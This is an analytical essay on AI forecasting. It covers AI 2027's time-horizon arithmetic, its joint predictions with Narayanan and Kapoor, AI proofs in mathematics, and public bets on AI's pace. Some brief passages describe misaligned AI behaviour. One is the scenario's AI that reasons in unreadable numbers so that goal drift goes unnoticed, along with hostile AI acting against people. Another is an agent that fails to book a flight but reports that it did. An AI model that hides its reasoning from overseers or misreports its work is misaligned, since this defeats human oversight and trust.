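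The security claims are precise, but outsiders can hardly verify them. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) adapts five levels from the research organisation RAND. A company at a given level has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching strength from stealing its best model within two months. Level 2 covers professional hackers with up to $10,000 to spend on a low-priority target. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders with up to $1 million, and level 4 covers ordinary operations by state intelligence agencies. Level 5 covers a government's top-priority operations, which might cost $1 billion. Dean expected the leading American company to reach level 4 only after the Chinese theft, and thought that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year of top-priority government effort. A theft would show that a company's defences had failed, but the absence of a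 known theft could mean good security, a lack of serious attempts or an undetected success.

Much of the table is consistent with both the short-timeline view and the normal technology view. Both imply higher benchmark scores, but AI 2027 also predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users in mid-2025 and that the US Department of Defense would adopt AI slowly in late 2026 because of its bureaucracy. Narayanan and Kapoor could have made both of those predictions in their own essay. The two sides disagree about research uplift and what follows from it, and most of the evidence on those claims is inside the companies.

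### How the dates come out as 2027

AI 2027 dates the superhuman coder by extending METR's measurements of time horizons. In an early copy of the text, which a reader called Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the horizon starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months. Each later doubling is 15% easier than the one before. A superhuman coder needs a horizon slightly above one year.

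Going from 30 minutes to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes twelve doublings. If "15% easier" means that each doubling takes 15% less time, the total is:

4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 23 months

Counting from April 2025, the twelve doublings end in March 2027. At four months each, they would have taken 48 months and ended in spring 2029, so the assumption that doublings get quicker brings the end date forward by about two years. The authors gave three reasons for this assumption: the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one day to two, AI would be doing part of the research by then, and the trend since 2024 had been faster than the longer-term trend. But leaving aside any help from AI, Lifland thought steady and accelerating doubling equally likely, at 45% each, while Jurkovic gave steady doubling 50% and accelerating doubling 40%.

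The website also had a graph of this path, which the project replaced in December 2025 because it had generated the original curve incorrectly. Readers who had saved the old graph were therefore judging AI 2027 by different horizons from readers who saw the new one.

The later dates follow from a separate calculation. AI 2027 estimates that humans alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It then assumes that AI would multiply the speed of research by 5 at the start of that period and by 25 at the end. This shortens the work to about four months, and the story allows five. By the last quarter of 2027, the multipliers are so large that the background papers disagree. The "Compute Forecast" gives 2,000 for the end of the year and the "Security Forecast" gives 1,000, so neither figure should be scored as a prediction.

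### Why the scenario ran ahead of its authors

The authors didn't think a superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive in 2027. In the early text that Manuel copied, their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2030, and the single years they thought most likely were 2027 and 2028. The median can be later than the most likely year because such forecasts have a long tail, which covers the chance that AI arrives decades late.

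A hypothetical forecaster might give a superhuman coder a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 50% later, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029, and the odds against 2027 would be more than four to one. Lifland's actual forecast had a tail at least this long, with an 80% confidence interval from 2026 to beyond 2050.

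Writing a story one step at a time can also make its timeline too short. Suppose each of five steps will most likely take four months but might take two years. An author who uses the most likely length for each step gets a story of 20 months, although at least one long delay is quite probable. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began in 2024 and moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

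Several newspapers and magazines missed the distinction. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to reports in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some had implied that the authors were confident of a 2027 date. Inc reported in its headline that Kokotajlo predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but even in the scenario, as Alexander summarised it, the earliest that hostile AI might move against people is 2030. Others had compared the most likely year given in 2025 with a median from the new forecast. The same comparison for the invented forecaster above would show a delay of almost three years, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

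The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. They were in an expandable box deep in the story and in a table in a background paper. The foreword to the AI Futures Project's PDF edition says that "much of this is guesswork" but gives no median. The team added a note to the website's foreword in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The press was wrong to report the scenario as a confident forecast, though having a year in the title made that reading likely.

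The gap affects how to read any score. AI 2027 takes about 23 months to get from publication to a superhuman coder. An author whose median was the middle of 2028 expected it to take about 39 months, and so should have expected events to move at roughly 0.6x the scenario's pace. A pace of 0.65x would be about what that author expected, and faster than someone with a 2030 median expected. This estimate is rough because the delays might all come late, with the first two years on schedule.

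### The watch list for 2026

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project named the indicators it would follow for the rest of the year and gave a threshold for most of them.

The first was uplift. The scenario has AI making AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the project said it would watch for studies and surveys of this effect. It already had two, with conflicting results. In METR's randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. In Anthropic's survey of its technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Neither measured the speed of AI research as a whole, which the project thought would rise by much less than coding speed because of limited computing power.

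AI 2027 also predicted annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 2.75-fold to reach $55 billion. That is between Kokotajlo's thresholds of twofold and fourfold growth, so he had not committed to any change if revenue exactly matched the scenario.

The project gave two figures for AI's coding time horizon at the end of 2026. Its April 2025 model, set to reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. Its newer model, adjusted by hand to run at the same speed, implies about a year. If both figures mean working time, the second is about 17 times the first. An AI with a horizon of two working months in December 2026 would be ahead of the April 2025 model's schedule but far behind the newer one's.

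The last item was harder benchmarks. The project had set no thresholds and registered no predictions for them because they did not exist when it wrote the scenario, and it hoped people would build more during 2026. Forecasters can learn from scores on such benchmarks but cannot use them to show that a 2025 forecast was wrong.

AI 2027 warned that even with all this evidence, it would probably be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would begin in 2027. In its scenario, uplift is only 1.9x in December 2026, then rises to 4x in March 2027 and 50x in September. A world heading for takeoff in 2027 could look much like one heading for it in 2030 at the end of 2026, so even perfect data on the watch list might have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The warning was honest, but it was also convenient because it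 put off the decisive test for another year.

### What would have counted against it

AI 2027's early figures for benchmarks, revenue and valuation were specific enough to be proved wrong. If progress falls short of them, the four-step method gives a later forecast. AI 2027 described its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest because it mostly extended existing trends in a straight line.

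AI 2027 also names one observation that would undercut its account of the danger. In the story, the AI that automates coding in March 2027 stops reasoning in English and thinks in strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, it would be much easier to notice when their goals had gone wrong, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This comes close to a proper advance commitment, although the same passage allows for substitutes for the numbers, such as an efficient artificial language that people find hard to follow.

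The forecasters said much less about what would refute their larger claim, that automating AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. Their four-step method turns slow progress into a later date. A pace of 0.65x delays the takeoff, 0.3x delays it further, and they named no pace so slow that they would abandon the scenario. The method allows that events could veer off in another direction, but the project gave no test for telling that apart from a delay. One possible test is whether a company that had automated its coding was still making progress no faster than before two or three years later. The scenario's text makes even this test hard to use. AI 2027 has AI go from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything in about a year, but says it is plausible that this could take up to five times as long. That five-year period starts whenever AI becomes able to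 do most of an engineer's job.

Other conditions that would excuse a missed date are reasonable but undefined. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes no catastrophe, no major supply disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, but they did not say how large a slowdown would excuse a missed date. Many of the story's qualitative claims also lack a threshold. It says that by late 2025 companies "frequently" update their models, and a reader who commented on the project's grades had taken this to mean retraining every day or week on the latest news. The project named no outside judge for such disputes, so its authors decided what the words had meant.

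## What the two groups jointly predicted in November 2025

The joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a closed workshop in July 2025 on how far AI might automate AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held the workshop. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none, though they still had very different views of the long run.

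Carlini turned his conversations with both sides into a first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Narayanan and Kapoor signed for the normal technology view, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for AI 2027.

### The joint claims

| Joint claim | Date | What the two sides still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI will speed up research, but not dramatically, and will mostly work as a tool | Until strong AGI | Whether AI stops being "normal" somewhat earlier |
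| AI could match or beat human experts on most of today's benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about useful work |
| AI agents may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | How soon developers will fix this |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Start of 2029 | How likely "probably" is |
| People still do most jobs, and AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | How long this will last |
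| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | None | How much more it will matter |

The benchmark claim covers every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of mid-2025. The authors thought it might also extend to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles presented as a test of general intelligence. They also thought a single system could beat all these benchmarks without special tuning for each one. But they only called this outcome possible, so they wouldn't be proved wrong if a benchmark were still unbeaten in 2030.

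Scores have since risen quickly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The joint essay doesn't list either test by name, and a high percentage doesn't mean AI beats the best human on every question. Still, the math score is close to the maximum more than a year before the end of the period named in the essay.

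Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the benchmark claim because they don't treat scores as a measure of usefulness. An AI could fix the software bugs in SWE-bench better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also see a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They treat RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR has timed people on, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The two sides would therefore draw different conclusions from a perfect score on RE-Bench, even though it would fulfil their joint prediction.

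The flight claim concerns rare, serious errors. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send a customer to London instead of Paris. The two groups wouldn't be very surprised if, in 2029, an AI sometimes got lost on the airline's website, failed to book anything and then reported that it had. The AI 2027 group thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected the fixes to take much longer.

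The two groups agreed even less firmly about strong AGI. The AI 2027 authors accepted that it would probably not arrive before 2029, "though only barely", since their median dates ran from 2030 to 2035. Suppose one forecaster gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 1%. Both can agree that it probably won't. If it does, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by 40 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio favours the second by only 99 to 60, or about 1.65 to 1.

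The comparison with the internet has no date or measure, so nobody can score it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, but think people would still have plenty to do, including controlling the AI. AI 2027 predicts that AI on the scale of the internet will very rapidly be followed by AI more important than any previous technology.

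### Whether AI has discovered new science

The claim about science predicts what AI will be unable to do in early 2029. One clear counterexample in 2026 is enough to refute it, since AI is unlikely to lose the ability by then. Several possible counterexamples came from mathematics.

The first came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than *n*. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had given it a collection of Erdős's problems without targeting this one. Outside mathematicians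 checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

A result from August 2026 is an even better test of independence. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the relevant points lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself.

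Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas numerically and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". Claude found the partial result while working toward the larger goal, searched 54 papers to check that it was new, and wrote it up. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians did.

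On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several different checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

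This is the most famous of the results, but it is weaker evidence of independence than the August one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simplified setting, and guiding the work to the right analogous problem. Claude began to outpace him only after that. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had not yielded any new techniques. That is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account, in which Claude supplied a step that he thought would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

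OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is harder to classify, because a finished proof doesn't show how much people steered the model that wrote it. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications by the obvious method. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof on 2 October that 9/4 is achievable, and that several researchers soon found their own proofs. Shpilka (2026) added an explicit procedure in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, and reported that it had formalised the exponent in Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly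 Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the model had also settled another old question along the way, which OpenAI missed until two outside mathematicians noticed it.

Whether these results refute the joint claim depends on what "independently" means, which the authors did not define. It could mean that the AI finds the main ideas and completes the argument itself after someone else poses the problem. The unit distance and August results meet that standard. Similarly, a doctoral student gets credit for solving a problem that a supervisor suggested, and most scientists ask colleagues to check their work.

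A stricter meaning would require AI to decide which questions matter and to recognise when its own answers are important. OpenAI wrote in May that people still do this, and the overlooked result in the matrix paper suggests they don't always do it well. The August result partly meets even this standard, because Claude was pursuing a different goal and chose for itself what to salvage. But Sumner had chosen the subject and told Claude to continue after it failed.

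What counts as "new" is also debatable. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" in its work on unit distances. It applied known tools from number theory to a geometric problem where few people had expected them to help. Much good human mathematics also applies known tools in unfamiliar fields. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the August result seemed to provide the "new real idea" its problem had needed.

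On the ordinary reading, the joint prediction had failed for mathematics by August 2026 at the latest, more than two years before its date. Many other sciences differ from mathematics because even leading experts have to run one experiment before they can design the next. A proof needs no laboratory or patients, so mathematics avoids the slow feedback on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their speed limit.

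People drew different lessons from the Riemann proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, wrote that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Marcus stressed that mathematicians have Lean and a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics, which medicine and business lack. Both think AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much work can be checked this way. The question matters for AI 2027 mainly in AI research, where a program can easily test whether new code runs faster but scoring a choice of research direction is much harder. Williams raised the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, one of the tasks Narayanan had named as a test.

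### What agreement costs the commitments

The joint essay weakens many of the signs that people might otherwise have used to choose between the two views before 2029. For example, Narayanan had said that a good general personal assistant in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his evaluation, so success would still count against his view. But the AI 2027 authors now said they wouldn't be very surprised if assistants were still unreliable even at the end of 2029, so failure would hardly count against theirs. Since Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, they have to explain how AI might go from botching a flight booking to matching top humans at virtually everything in about a year. Automated AI research could in principle produce a jump that sudden, but observers would have very little time to see it coming.

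Both groups agreed that until strong AGI arrives, automating part of AI research will leave the rest as a bottleneck, so overall progress will not speed up dramatically. In the AI 2027 scenario, research runs four times as fast in March 2027, when AI has automated coding but can't yet match the best human researchers. If a fourfold speed-up counts as dramatic, the scenario contradicts the joint claim. In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors partly allowed for this by saying that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI. A measured speed-up of that size would still be surprising on Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

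### The promised metrics

The essay ended with a call for metrics that could tell the two futures apart early, and its authors wrote that they were working on some together. The closest thing to a result is the CSET workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months later. Larsen is a co-author, and the acknowledgments thank Kapoor and Carlini for their contributions. However, the report came from the July discussions, not from the collaboration announced in the essay.

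Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automated AI research might develop:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and the productivity gain grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle:** Automation continues, but each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do set the overall pace. The name comes from a rule about bottlenecks in computing.
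- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

Early on, it is hard to tell which side is right, because a bottleneck that hasn't appeared may not exist or may not have been reached yet. Toner and colleagues found that each side could also explain away evidence against it. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software that someone would soon improve. When AI automated more research tasks, people who expected slow progress could answer that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

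Their list of indicators covered broad abilities (such as learning new skills on the job), benchmarks for research tasks, and signs from inside AI companies. They ordered the research tasks from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and suggested measuring how quickly AI advances from one to the next. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and warned that evidence about those might arrive only shortly before full automation. The company sign most relevant to the dispute is whether human researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do, as the expanding-pie account implies they will.

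The list includes what to observe but no threshold at which either side should concede. Most of the inside information also becomes public only when companies volunteer it. Both groups had agreed in Asterisk that governments should require AI developers to be more open, partly because rapid improvement would be dangerous if a company kept it secret.

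## Money bets on the pace of AI

In Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen promised new metrics, but they staked no money on their differences. Other people have, including Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who have a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The philosopher William MacAskill and two allies also have a bet with the economist Benjamin Moll and one ally about American economic growth. None of these seven people belongs to either author group, though the AI Futures Project thanks Marcus, Brundage and MacAskill on its *About Us* page for reviewing drafts of AI 2027.

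### Marcus against Brundage

Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. That December, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between him and Marcus on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

The tasks about novels, code and proofs come from a $500,000 challenge that Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) made to Elon Musk, which also included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage dropped physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics. The judges won't rule until after the deadline, so the right-hand column below is an estimate.

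| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain its characters and plot twist, and know when to laugh | Plausible |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it leaves unsaid | Probably met |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Plausible, depending on how many errors the judges allow |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Uncertain, because "almost any" is a demanding standard |
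| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible, depending on how many errors the judges allow |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Plausible, but "reliably" has no number attached |
| Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human help | Uncertain, and largely a matter of taste |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | Uncertain, and largely a matter of taste |
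| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | A strong case, from mathematics |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably within reach |

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025 but could not do four of the ten tasks. Marcus had forecast that no single system would solve more than four that year. Mathematical results from 2026 strengthen Brundage's case on two tasks. For the discovery task, he can point to the unit distance result and to Claude's August result on the Riemann hypothesis. To credit him with that task, the judges would have to count mathematics as science and treat a man typing "keep going" as little or no human involvement.

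Marcus and Brundage softened the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. AI must now convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may use only results already in formal libraries, or results the AI can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage had not yet set that number. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than anything this test requires, but the AI must convert all 20 papers to pass.

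Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel of judges together and give it broad discretion, including months to deliberate if necessary. The judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. They may not fail AI on a task merely because nobody had a commercial reason to build a system for it. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, but they may not use ten entirely separate systems. These rules are fair to Brundage, but they require the judges to estimate what someone could have built, which is harder than checking what someone did build.

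Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even on average. Marcus could therefore think Brundage had an 80% chance of winning and still find the bet attractive. They later added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In an early forecast, the 54 participants in the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

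Even if AI manages every other task, Brundage needs at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. A reader commented under the announcement that these three verge on superintelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. If AI had a 95% chance at each of the other seven tasks and a 50% chance at each of these three, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 74% chance of passing eight or more. That would be remarkable progress, but still a poor bet for Brundage at his odds. The example shows how hard it is to pass eight of the ten tasks, although the true chances aren't independent, since one better model would help with many tasks at once.

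Both men have also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 in any case, and if he loses, he gives up only the choice of charity. His odds are therefore weaker evidence that he is 91% confident than they would be if losing cost him $20,000.

### The growth bet of August 2026

MacAskill's side has bet that AI will soon cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out three separate bets, which the parties agreed to in mid-August on the social network X.

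| Bets on explosive growth | Risks | Bets against it | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18% in that year, but MacAskill's side would not win because GDP per person would be no higher than before the recession.

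The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US government agency that measures GDP. The agency revises its estimates, so if a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for its third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If the agency stops publishing the figures, a neutral arbiter will settle the bet, but the parties haven't chosen one yet. They put no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations.

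The break-even probability is the same for all three pairs. For MacAskill it is the *p* at which his expected gain equals his expected loss:

*p* × $40,000 = (1 − *p*) × $10,000, so *p* = 20%

If he thinks the chance is 30%, he expects to gain $12,000 − $7,000 = $5,000. If Moll thinks it is 5%, he expects to gain $9,500 − $2,000 = $7,500. At least if they care only about the money, the bet shows that he puts the chance above 20% and Moll puts it below, but not how far apart they are. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sided with Moll but judged that neither side was bluffing.

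A win for MacAskill would be strong evidence against the normal technology view, which expects economic effects to take decades. A win for Moll would be weaker evidence for it, because MacAskill would lose even if output per person grew by 10% a year until the end of 2033. At that rate output per person would roughly double, growing far faster than it did in the early decades of electricity.

Kokotajlo would have more trouble explaining a win for Moll. In a 2025 debate with Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast, he said the economy would look much the same in 2027 but the world would probably be "utterly radically transformed" by 2030. Others who expect fast AI progress would have less trouble. Taylor quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett as expecting no year of 15% US growth through 2029, even though Barnett thought AI 2027 would look roughly right until about then.

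### What money is worth after a boom

The 20% figure assumes that a dollar won is worth the same to either side. Discounting, the smaller complication, matters only because the two payments would fall on different dates. MacAskill's side would collect as soon as a qualifying figure appeared, perhaps in 2030, but would pay only in early 2034. At a real interest rate of 5%, collecting in mid-2030 lowers the break-even probability from 20% to about 17%.

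A boom's effect on the value of money might matter much more. If it makes everyone rich, an extra $40,000 does less for the winner than it would today, and if AI brings disaster, the money may be useless. The bet adjusts all payments for consumer prices, which preserves what the money can buy, but the winner may still need it less. If a dollar after a boom is worth *v* times as much to MacAskill as a dollar in a world without one, his break-even probability becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 4*v*).

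| Value of a post-boom dollar (*v*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

Someone who gives explosive growth a 40% chance should therefore refuse the bet if a post-boom dollar is worth only a quarter as much to them. They would need odds of at least 6 to 1. The same effect helps Moll, because he would pay out after a boom, when he could most easily spare the money. But a worker who expects AI to take their job might need money more after a boom. If *v* were 2, the break-even probability would fall to 11%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so his *v* depends on how much good such a charity could still do after a boom.

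One remedy is to bet in shares. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan described a 2023 bet with Barnett on whether gross world product will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. If it does, Caplan will pay the value at that time of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index in July 2023. If it doesn't, Barnett will pay the value of $500 invested in the same way. Caplan reasoned that if Barnett was right, a fixed $2,000 would be trivial by 2043. Barnett has a similar bet with Ted Sanders for twice the amounts, and both bets have the same 20% break-even point as the 2026 growth bet. Shares let the payout grow with the market, but they don't help a winner who no longer needs money or has died.

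Someone who bets that the world will end can use the winnings only if they are paid in advance. Caplan (2017) therefore paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200 plus inflation if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The disadvantage is that the bet is also a loan. Doubling money in 13 years takes a real interest rate of about 5.5%, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that rates would stay lower than that.

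For the same reason, the deal is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is. Scott Sumner, commenting under Caplan's post, pointed out that ordinary debts such as mortgages also go unpaid if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 until 2030 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 if the world survived, compared with $200 under the bet, and would repay neither if it didn't. The loan would be cheaper however likely he thought doom was. At 5.5% above inflation, the two would cost the same. Yudkowsky commented that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive.

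Another commenter noted that Caplan has to worry about default, since Yudkowsky's ability to repay may depend on how seriously he takes the end of the world. Advance payment therefore moves the risk of not being paid from the believer to the sceptic, because the believer has little reason to save for 2030.

### Bets by the two author groups

In one such bet, Kokotajlo received $1,000 and agreed to repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI by mid-2030. Ramana Kumar, whom AI 2027 thanks as a reviewer, will decide whether there is convincing evidence of AGI. Ignoring interest, Kokotajlo would expect to profit if he thought the chance of AGI by then was above 9%, so the bet doesn't show that he considers it likely.

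In January 2025 he leaned against taking a larger bet, for $10,000 a side, on whether superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2028. He said that he valued money before AGI far more than money after it, and that he could take out an ordinary loan if he wanted cash early. He said he had already made several bets, worth about $1,000 in total, to prove that he was serious, even though they were not financially rational.

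The AI 2027 team invited more offers of bets when it published the scenario, and the AI Futures Project confirmed two soon afterwards. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. Even odds made sense for the team only if it thought AI had a better than 50% chance of reaching the milestone by then. That was consistent with Kokotajlo's median of 2028, but some of his co-authors had later medians.

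Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". The AI 2027 team will win $800 if the scenario is at least as accurate as the post as of April 2028, and will pay $100 if it isn't. The judges will come from a list of three people, including Philip Tetlock, and the three best AI systems at the time. The team breaks even if its chance of winning is 11%, but whoever wrote the announcement complained that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, this means the writer thought the chance was below 11%.

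The team found that most other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Winning ten such bets would pay ten times as much as winning one but provide no more evidence. The team preferred conditional bets about what would follow an explosion if one occurred. It also promised at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario.

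There appears to be no public record of Lifland betting personally on these questions, or of Narayanan or Kapoor accepting, offering or refusing a bet. On the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan and Kokotajlo argued for more than an hour without either proposing one. Their forecasts differed enough to bet on, since Narayanan did not foresee large-scale job replacement by 2030, while Kokotajlo expected an economy that could run without people to exist by then. Narayanan said that the two sides differ partly over the role of probability estimates. This may explain why he hasn't bet, but a bettor doesn't have to publish a probability. Accepting Moll's side of the growth bet would commit Narayanan only to a chance below 20%, if he valued money equally whether he won or lost.

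### Standing offers and an early defeat

Sceptics have repeatedly offered to bet against short timelines. Vasco Grilo, for example, commented on a forum post announcing the AI Futures Project's scenario with an offer to bet up to $10,000. He accepted that the bet wouldn't suit people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, but considered that view extreme. When someone objected that a bank might offer better terms, he replied that someone who believed in short timelines should borrow until another loan was no longer worthwhile and then take his bet as well.

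Grilo found at least two people to bet with. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* records a €10,000 bet with a deadline at the end of 2027. Colbourn explained that he couldn't get a bank loan because his income was small and irregular, and that he also wanted people to back their views with money. In the other bet, with the forecaster David Manheim, Grilo staked $2,000 on US unemployment staying below 8% in 2027. Unemployment is useful to bet on because the government publishes it and it measures the effects of AI, not just its abilities. But a recession unrelated to AI could also push it above 8%.

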